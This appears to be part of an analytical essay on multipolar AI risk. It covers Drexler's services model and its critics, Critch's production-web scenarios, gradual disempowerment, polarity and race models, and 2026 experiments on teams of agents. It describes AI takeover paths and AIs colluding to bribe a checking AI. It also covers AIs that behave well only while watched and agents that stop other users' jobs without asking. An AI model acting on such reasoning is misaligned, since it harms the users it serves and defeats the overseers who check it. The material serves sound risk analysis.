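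### Too weak to matter or too strong to be safe?

Soares argued that separate services would be either too weak to matter or capable enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. Three years earlier, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the report with its author, had made a similar point as a matter of degree. *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) argues that the more powerful a service is, the harder it is to make safe, and the less powerful it is, the harder it is to combine with others into something that can compete with a unified agent.

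Ngo accepts much of the forecast. He thinks AI services will probably be able to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single system that outperforms humans at nearly everything. For example, an AI might learn from court documents how to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding law as a lawyer does.

But he doubts that people can divide harder work into separate pieces. While writing his comments, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on years of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Systems that learn their own organization also tend to outperform systems whose parts people have specified. And if many services need the same mental skills, it is more efficient to build those skills once.

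Drexler answers that the most capable things today are organizations. Nobody is an expert in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations at once, and a chemical company doesn't need such a person, because the jobs share little information. He also mentions a 2017 translation network with thousands of small sub-networks. A managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few of them, and during training they specialized in different features of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned these specialties.

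This is a good answer to the charge that services must be weak. It is less convincing on the other half of the dilemma, where Drexler relies on the claim that great ability does not bring open-ended goals with it. That claim is easier to believe of a translator than of a service that manages other services for months. Ngo concentrates on the managing service. To carry out any task at all by combining other services, it would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make and monitor long plans. If it acquired a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Developers could divide the manager into bounded parts too, but it is again unclear whether the divided version could compete.

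### Competition and the general agent

Competition might also lead companies to remove people from decision-making. Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company might then let one AI system make all its decisions and tell that system to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

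Drexler thinks the pressure to hand decisions to AI will be strong only where speed matters. Missile defense and financial trading, for example, have to happen faster than people can react. Strategy leaves more time, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people a list of excellent options. The United States developed its nuclear strategy over decades, although that strategy includes very quick strikes. He adds that leaders will want to keep their authority.

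Executives may want to keep making the decisions, but a leader who can't judge the options is choosing almost at random among an AI's proposals. If firms that hand over their decisions to AI grow faster, they will take business from firms that don't, even if the slower firms' managers want to keep their jobs. An evolutionary game model could compare the two strategies, and the result would depend on how often an AI makes a disastrous decision that a human would have caught.

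Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report in 2019, expected services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually, as developers gained enough computing power, data and model capacity. He separated the question of whether a system consists of understandable modules from the question of whether it pursues long-range goals. An integrated, opaque system might still stick to bounded tasks, so someone can reject Drexler's prediction about modules and accept his point about goals.

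Ngo concludes that research should prioritize unified agents even if services come first, which resembles the weak version of the argument for irrelevance. He expects agents to overtake services and to be much more likely to cause a catastrophe. If agents carried a 50 percent risk and services a 5 percent risk, removing a tenth of the risk from agents would lower it by 5 percentage points, while removing nine tenths of the risk from services would lower it by only 4.5. Ngo is less confident of this conclusion than of his other claims, and it depends on the numbers. If services carried a 20 percent risk and research could halve it, the reduction would be 10 points.

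### The services picture in 2026

Drexler expected narrow, separate systems, but AI has not developed that way, and Ngo and Shah were closer to the truth on this point. In 2019 different networks recognized faces, played Go and translated text, and Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge. In 2026 a single general model can translate, write software, interpret pictures, answer medical questions and plan a long project, and a few such models do most of the work done by AI.

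Drexler had acknowledged much of it by 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems, and that large language models had significantly weakened, but not refuted, his claim that general agents would be more complicated to build. He also thought somebody would probably develop general agents, but he still saw no persuasive case that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an organization of task-focused ones.

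Other parts of his picture hold up well.

| What Drexler expected | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Narrow systems, each for its own kind of task | A few general models do nearly all kinds of tasks |
| People use AI task by task, through many services | Mostly true: many products, often built on the same models |
| Many copies run at once and work together | True, sometimes in large teams |
| AI research speeds up as AI takes over its tasks | True, with people still directing the work |
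| No single system contains most of the world's AI ability | True of any one running copy, less clear of a model or a company |

A programming product can use one general model for many limited tasks. The developer gives the model written instructions, access to certain files and permission to run certain programs. One copy of the model divides the job and assigns parts of it to other copies, some of which write code while others test or review it. The first copy then assembles the result. Another company can turn the same model into a customer service agent by changing the instructions and tools. Drexler commented in 2023 that generality makes specialization easier, so a general model can be a cheap way to produce many services.

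But the limits on such a service are often weaker than he had in mind. His translator could do little except translate, while a general model working as a translator keeps most of its other abilities. Its instructions, extra training and permissions hold it to the task. When users ask for longer projects and grant wider permissions, the service becomes more like the open-ended agent he hoped people would not need.

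Research has developed roughly as he described. Estimates that METR and the AI Futures Project made in late 2026 imply that AI is already speeding up AI development substantially, while human researchers still set the direction. But this has not brought equal access. Most customers rent the leading models from a few companies, which can withdraw them or keep better ones for their own use, and the models that anyone can download are months behind.

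In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea of distributed general intelligence in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that safety research has mostly assumed a single general AI, but that general abilities might first appear in groups of agents that are not general on their own but have complementary skills, which they call "patchwork AGI". Since testing each agent would not reveal what the group can do, they propose keeping agents in controlled markets that are wholly or partly closed off from the ordinary economy. In these markets, rules would govern transactions, agents would earn reputations, and overseers could check the records.

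This proposal builds on Drexler's concern with interaction and offers a plan for governing it. Its main weakness is that companies would have to keep their agents inside the controlled markets even when the open economy paid better. Whether they would do so depends on the behavior of many competing actors.

The patchwork picture only partly fits present products, because a team's members are often copies of one model with the same strengths and blind spots. Shared blind spots can weaken the checks and balances that both proposals rely on. If five independent reviewers each overlook a certain flaw one time in five, all five will overlook it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies with the same blind spot may all overlook it one time in five. Drexler calls diversity among AI systems essential to independent checks.

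Shared goals would cause a similar problem. If training gave a widely used AI model an unintended goal, copies of it in thousands of products could share that goal, whichever firm was using them. They might behave like separate services for years and then, in the right circumstances, all turn against their users without negotiating. A system-level model that counted each copy as an independent actor would miss this risk, so a modeler needs to know how many different AI models are running as well as how many agents.

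## If several powerful AI systems coexist, does their interaction decide the outcome?

Several writers argue that competition and trade among many AIs and firms could make humanity permanently lose control of its future, even if no single AI, company or state ever gained a decisive strategic advantage. In this scenario, competition rewards organizations that hand more decisions to AI, so people make fewer of the important decisions. Eventually people depend so heavily on the automated organizations that they can't take those decisions back. If these writers are right, nobody could foresee the disaster by studying one AI at a time.

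### The production web

Andrew Critch, one of the researchers whose plans Soares criticized, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2021 post made up largely of stories, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the main story, technology companies sell software to help managers run a business, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Firms that let the software make decisions work faster and make better deals, so other firms have to copy them or fall behind. The mostly automated firms begin to trade with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. This "production web" eventually needs nothing from outside companies, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all its workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

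People enjoy very cheap goods, so hardly anyone can show in court that the firms have harmed them. Regulators can't trace the firms' money, because the firms no longer use human-run banks. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everybody agrees that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, people need the firms' factories to live and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

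Critch then changes the details, but every variant ends with human extinction. In one variant, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In the fastest variant, automated trading organizations have deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and three of them later divide the Earth into sectors to avoid fighting one another.

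He calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that friend alone.

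In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI would change little, because a competitor would take over its business. Critch therefore recommends reducing the pressure, for example by finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. He also recommends giving each AI strong preferences against pushing people aside, and thinks both measures are arguably necessary.

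He also describes a "flash war", in which two countries build systems that detect attacks and automatically retaliate with everything they have, and one system malfunctions. Putting human officers in charge doesn't help if they are ordered to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Better detectors would make the war less likely, but the policy of answering threats with threats would remain.

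The stories show how a catastrophe could happen without a dominant actor, but not how likely it is. They assume that the most efficient firm always wins quickly, although large companies can stay inefficient for decades and customers sometimes prefer to deal with people. Four variants with the same ending don't establish that the process is robust, because Critch chose the endings. Researchers could use a system-level model to vary how fast firms lose customers or how strictly governments regulate, and find out when the process stalls.

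Part of the trend is already a mainstream forecast. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become "agent-only" where AI agents are faster or cheaper than people, and that agents may eventually interact with each other more than people interact with either agents or other people.

### Would well-aligned AI prevent it?

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano asked why the firms' owners end up with nothing. A firm whose AI does what its shareholders want would automate and invest as efficiently as its rivals, and would still give its shareholders the proceeds in the end. Competition may force firms to produce and save a lot, but it doesn't determine what they eventually do with their wealth. If food or oxygen ran short, an AI that served its owners would work as hard to secure food and oxygen as other machines did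 to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story are simply misaligned.

He also thought that keeping human values would cost very little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income and one group reinvests 95 percent, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested. The group's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so the group keeps 69 percent of its original share.

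Critch answered that the disadvantage would come from supervision. In his example, a company's board at first meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would fall behind. The AI obeys each instruction and still drifts away from what the board cares about. Christiano replied that an AI that behaves well only while people can check it is a central example of the misalignment that alignment research tries to prevent.

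Christiano and Critch disagree partly about the meaning of "aligned", but also about how much keeping an AI on course will slow a firm's growth. Suppose careless firms double in size ten times. If supervision lowers a careful firm's growth rate by 1 percent, the careful firm ends up 93 percent as large as a careless one. If supervision halves its growth rate, it ends up 3 percent as large. Christiano's conclusion follows if supervision slows growth only slightly, and Critch's worry is serious if it slows growth a lot.

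Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would let the process run to the end. A handful of powers control most of the world's economy and even more of its computing industry, so they are few enough to bargain with one another and strong enough to accept some loss of efficiency. Honest AI advisers would warn these powers' leaders that unregulated competition would kill the leaders too. Shulman compared this with the way the superpowers have avoided nuclear war, but conceded that the situation could change if AI let small firms and countries match the superpowers.

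Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competing cultures would race to the bottom until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. He did not derive these figures from a model.

Christiano and Shulman make a good case that reliable alignment would remove most of the danger in Critch's stories, but they don't show that interaction is unimportant. Shulman himself considered competitive pressure the main reason people would give poorly aligned AIs enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

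### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano asked about shareholders, but most people live mainly on their wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they could not function without people. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

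In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up around 60 percent of the economy's output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. People spend what they earn on things they want, so the economy tends to produce those things. If AI does the work, most of that money stops going to workers, and the economy produces what whoever receives it instead wants.

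Kulveit and colleagues expect several incentives to push firms toward replacing human workers with AI, including competitive pressure like that in Critch's stories. A firm can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human work but mostly not to AI. People who expect automation also stop investing in the skills it will replace, which makes replacement more likely.

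A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. If citizens ask it to protect their jobs, the companies can use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion, and the resulting rules make the companies richer. This process doesn't require any AI to plot against anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues think these links between systems would make most attempts to stop it in one place fail.

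The damage could be hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities. Suppose AI-run activity makes up 10 percent of an economy and grows 30 percent a year, while the human part grows 2 percent a year. After 20 years the human part is almost 50 percent larger, but its share of the economy has fallen from 90 percent to about 7 percent. If AI-run firms then outbid people for land and energy, people could buy less than before even though the human part of the economy had never shrunk.

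Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many countries they have strong political influence and good pensions, so democratic institutions can protect people whose labor nobody needs. But retired people have worked in the past and live among taxpayers who expect to retire themselves, so it is uncertain whether the same institutions would last if hardly anyone worked. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making individual AIs do what their designers intend is not enough.

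The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer after the advances of 2026, but a treaty or a pause could still interrupt progress.

### Small failures that add up

Kasirzadeh generalizes the multipolar reply with her accumulative hypothesis, in which small harms add up to a collapse. She borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model, starts the process. In propagation, the problem spreads to other systems that depend on the model. In a cascade, each system builds on the errors of the last, so the damage grows as it spreads. In a catastrophic transition, the accumulated damage pushes the whole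 network past a threshold, and it changes abruptly.

Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040 that she calls MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible. Hackers can get into homes through connected mirrors and refrigerators, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy with domestic problems to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

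None of the earlier problems would have ended civilization on its own, and the same attack on a healthier society might have caused a month of disruption. Similarly, the fire in the ring of six firms mattered because of how the firms depended on one another.

Kasirzadeh also describes the takeover by a single superintelligence as a process that spreads through connected systems. The AI gains control of computers, then uses them to gain influence over factories, power grids and markets, and nothing counteracts its growing power. In her account, the two kinds of catastrophe differ in how many sources they have and how the damage spreads, but connections matter in both. She proposes central controls like those on nuclear weapons to address a single superintelligence, and many specialized monitors that share data, as financial regulators do, to address accumulating risks.

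Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover, since most of them did. MISTER is a thought experiment without numbers, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea.

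*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies the ways AI could cause disaster, likewise labels gradual loss of control as multi-agent and non-linear. This classification implies that much of the protection would have to come after developers release their systems, through managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

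### Does it matter how many AIs take power?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's case for concern about AI does not depend on a single system winning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks that case into six premises. The fifth is that AIs seeking power in ways nobody intended will, "in aggregate", permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. A thousand AIs that shared the world among themselves could disempower people as thoroughly as one.

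Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often merge when they discuss takeoff. Takeoff may be fast, discontinuous (faster than past trends suggested), or concentrated (leaving one group far ahead). It may also involve either an intelligence explosion or a single system that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks each could make a difference, but that serious risk could arise without any of them.

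More developers can also mean more chances for a mistake. If each developer independently had a 5 percent chance of releasing an AI that seeks power in this way, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40 percent with ten developers and 79 percent with thirty. Carlsmith notes that the chances may not be independent, because developers might all find alignment easy or all find it hard. One such AI among many would also face opposition from the rest, so a higher chance of some failure doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of catastrophe.

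### The polarity problem

*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, defines the polarity problem as calculating the probability of a unipolar outcome, in which one AI ends up in control, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking general AI exists. Their model measures everything in time.

The leading AI needs a period T to complete its takeoff and a further period A to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts its own takeoff after a lag L, also needs T to complete it, and then needs a period D to prepare a defense. The leader wins if its attack is ready before the rival's defense:

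T + A < L + T + D

T cancels from both sides, leaving A < L + D. If this holds, one AI ends up in control; otherwise, both survive. The table gives illustrative cases.

| Lag (L) | Time to prepare a defense (D) | Time to prepare an attack (A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5 days | 10 days | One AI in control |
| 3 days | 5 days | 10 days | Both survive |
| 3 days | 8 days | 10 days | One AI in control |
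| None | 12 days | 10 days | One AI in control |

The model favors the leader, because its rival has to catch up as well as prepare a defense. The leader wins whenever either of these takes longer than its attack. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of someone who is confident that the rival is months behind and that the attack would take only days. The probabilities they assign in that case give at least a 92 percent chance of a unipolar outcome.

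Takeoff time cancels out in this model because the leader finishes first by the full length of the lag, however long takeoff lasts. This is surprising, since many writers expect a slow takeoff to produce several powers. But the result assumes that both AIs take equally long and that neither can defend itself until its takeoff is complete. If an AI could defend itself partway through, a slow takeoff would help the rival.

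It is also uncertain whether attack is quicker than defense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that in hacking, attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender has only a 1 percent chance of repairing the flaw the attacker found. A defender that finds and repairs 95 flaws stops 95 percent of such attacks, so the advantage may pass to defenders as both sides invest more. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that stopping a rival usually takes less time than dominating it. This is plausible where the defender only has to be able to retaliate, as with nuclear weapons.

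An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In an extended version of the model, the leader compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If a failed attack would leave it with 50, attacking is worthwhile whenever its chance of winning exceeds 20 percent. If retaliation would leave it with 0, its chance must exceed 60 percent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think attacks are likely unless failure would leave the attacker much worse off. Defending becomes more attractive when there are more AIs and when it is uncertain which of them is ahead. In this small system-level model, whether one AI takes control depends on what each expects the others to do.

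There is a tentative case for preferring several AI powers to one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI takes over, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many coexist, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to bargain as part of a coalition. But lasting war among the AIs could make a single power preferable, because people might die as bystanders.

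The example assumes that whether one AI shares human values is independent of whether the others do. If each of ten AIs has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one shares human values is about 65 percent. But if the developers all use the same methods, there might be a 10 percent chance that all ten share human values and a 90 percent chance that none does, and having ten would be no better than having one.

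### Could the AIs act as one?

Even AIs with different goals might join forces against people. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. They could confirm that a promise was binding by examining one another's code or reasoning about it. Humans couldn't check such promises or make believable ones. He therefore also rejected plans to have one AI check another's work, because an AI that designs a dangerous device could offer the checking AI a share of the future in return for approving it.

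Simple bargaining theory supports part of this. Suppose two equally strong AIs want resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting. An even split gives each 50. People who could neither fight for a share nor offer anything the AIs needed would have no bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary economic competition to leave people in the same weak position.

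This is a strong objection to relying on rivalry among AIs for safety, but it assumes that all the AIs have goals opposed to human interests. If two of the twenty were on humanity's side and all were equally strong, a bargain that divided resources by strength would give those two about a tenth of the resources to use for people. The objection also requires AIs to verify one another's promises, and an AI that can show its code to a rival still has to prove that it is running that code.

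If the AIs did form a perfect alliance, its goals would be a compromise, and the terms would depend on how strong each member was when they agreed. Earlier competition among their developers would have helped determine those strengths. But if no member cared about people, the terms would make no difference to human survival, and we would learn little about what most people want to know by modeling how the AIs reached them.

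### Would several powers last?

In a world with several powers, one might also come to dominate later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this possibility a second transition. Several AIs might emerge from takeoff close together, with none able to dominate. Then one might gain a decisive strategic advantage through a further breakthrough, such as a much better form of AI or a new weapon.

A very short lead could be enough by then. If two superintelligences were three days apart, and their research were so fast that developing the new weapon took ten hours, the leader would finish more than two days before its rival. Bostrom adds that superintelligent advisers would make the benefits of striking clear, and that digital minds could keep copies of themselves elsewhere, which would make retaliation less frightening. He notes that fast enough copying would cancel this advantage.

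Because a second transition is possible, it's unsafe to assume that a balance of power will last. The period of balance still matters, because the AIs and their owners might agree to inspect one another's research, or might destroy one another, and either would affect whether a second transition happened. If the period lasted only a few weeks, there would be little time for such agreements.

### Teams of today's agents

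Experiments on current AI agents offer some evidence about whether AIs coordinate well and whether how they are organized affects results. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of users requests that competed for a shared resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The tests covered up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each scenario for each arrangement.

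In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to get their changes into a shared program before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic, an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's appointment. The table gives average scores for two of Anthropic's models when the agents could exchange messages.

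| Setting | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Program changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and moved patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

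In the fourth setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team did.

Paliskara and colleagues found several reasons for the gap. In the budget task, the share of agents that did anything fell as teams grew. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, although some users lost their work. In the meal and travel tasks, agents often placed the order before reading messages from other agents.

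Messaging did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't send messages succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for those that could. The agents without messaging could still coordinate through the shared calendar and patients' notes.

Small changes closed much of the gap. In the budget task, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. In the clinic, better instructions raised the teams' success rate from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's rate. So the teams were capable of the job, and much of what they lacked was a rule about who should do what.

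Even identical agents can fail to coordinate, because copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice when they need to make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that had to choose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. All the agents received the same instructions and the same news that the larger service was working again. In all 24 runs of one version of the test, agents based on Anthropic's Haiku model all chose the larger service, so they completed six of a possible eight jobs and left the other service idle. If each agent had chosen the larger service with a probability of three in four, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

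These results are evidence against the idea that a group of today's agents automatically behaves like one agent. They are much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast, which concerns far stronger systems that could verify one another's promises. The easy fixes in *Worse Together* suggest that coordination could improve quickly. Scheduling patients is also very different from taking over a government, and AIs that shared a hidden goal might cooperate more easily than the paper's agents, which served users with competing requests.

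The experiments bear more directly on whether interaction matters. Paliskara and colleagues kept the model and the users' requests the same and changed only how the agents were arranged. In the budget task, the value of finished work was less than half as high without a coordinator. Part of the difference came from the coordinator seeing every request at once. Its better scores also give organizations a reason to put one AI in charge of many people's affairs, and if they all did so, there would be fewer independent systems.

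## If one actor will dominate anyway, what is left to model?

Even if one actor will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, the argument that system-level modeling is irrelevant still depends on its other two premises, one about the competition before that point and one about the winner's goals afterward.

### Why competing teams cut back on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI takes everything. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

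A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which hardly matters when capabilities range up to 20 but nearly always decides the race when they range up to 0.1.

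Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

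s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes complete precautions.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take risks with safety. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, because the runner-up would then have to give up every precaution to catch up. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 1 can take every precaution.

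The table gives the chance of disaster, by the model's formulas, when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity raises the risk here, and more teams and more information usually do too. But with two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each also knows the other's. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

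The most capable team wins in all three cases, so the race affects how dangerous the winner's AI is but not who wins. A team without rivals would take complete precautions, so all the danger in this model comes from competition. That conclusion depends on the assumption that complete precautions would remove all the danger.

Public benchmarks show AI developers roughly where their rivals stand, so the last column is probably closest to the present race. The three leading American companies appear to be only months apart, and in the model the danger is greatest when the lead is small and everyone knows about it.

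### How carelessness spreads

Companies rarely calculate an equilibrium and more often copy competitors who seem to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this process as an evolutionary game in which 100 developers race against one another in pairs. A careful developer pays for precautions. A careless one saves the money and works faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

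| Symbol | What it measures | Value in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps a careful developer needs to finish | 100 |
| B | Final prize | 10,000 |
| b | Income the two developers share at each step | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions at each step | 1 |
| s | Speed of a careless developer, if a careful one's is 1 | 1.5 |
| p_r | Chance that a developer who is always careless suffers a disaster | Varies |
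| p_fo | Chance, at each step, that others discover the carelessness, so that the developer earns nothing from that step | 50% |

Developers can also start out careful and then do whatever the rival did in the previous step. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. It switches half the time if the two earn the same, and 73 percent of the time if the other earns 10 more.

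A careful developer who won alone would earn 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 per step from the prize, so the income and costs at each step hardly matter. A careless developer finishes sooner and earns at a rate of 150, if it avoids disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Ignoring the small amounts, the average earnings per step are:

| Developer's strategy | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
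|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 |
| Careless | 60 | 30 |

A developer earns more by being careless whether its rival is careful or careless, so carelessness spreads. This happens even though two careful developers earn 50 each and two careless ones earn only 30 each. Adding developers who copy their rival's last move does not change this.

Developers as a group do better with care if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but care spreads only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). At this second threshold, care does as well as carelessness against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless. With s at 1.5, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78, which divide the chance of disaster into three ranges.

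| Chance of disaster | What is better for the developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

If careless developers were three times as fast, the middle range would run from 67 to 89 percent. The range also grows when more than two developers race, and with enough of them, there is no level of risk at which careful development spreads without regulation. This is because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer, who then wins the race.

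But when the prize is far away, careful developers usually prevail, because customers and inspectors matter more than finishing first. If the race takes a million steps, for example, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, compared with an income of 4. Han and colleagues also find cases where society would gain from encouraging more risk. So the belief that someone will soon win everything, which is supposed to make such models irrelevant, corresponds to the version of the model where competition most strongly favors carelessness.

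However, the ranges should not guide policy on superintelligence. The model counts only the developers' earnings, so a 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable in it if the gain in speed is large enough, but an AI takeover would hurt everyone. The developers in the model are also interchangeable, unlike real companies. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the work to networks in which some developers have much more influence than others.

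### Rivals who attack

In both race models, developers choose only how careful to be, but states can also attack one another's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect them to do so and call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival whether the project succeeds or its makers lose control of it, so a state that saw one coming would try to disable it. It might start by spying, then pay an insider to corrupt the training data, launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling system, and finally bomb the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment program. They think defense is impractical because data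 centers above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build, which would give rivals years to sabotage the construction.

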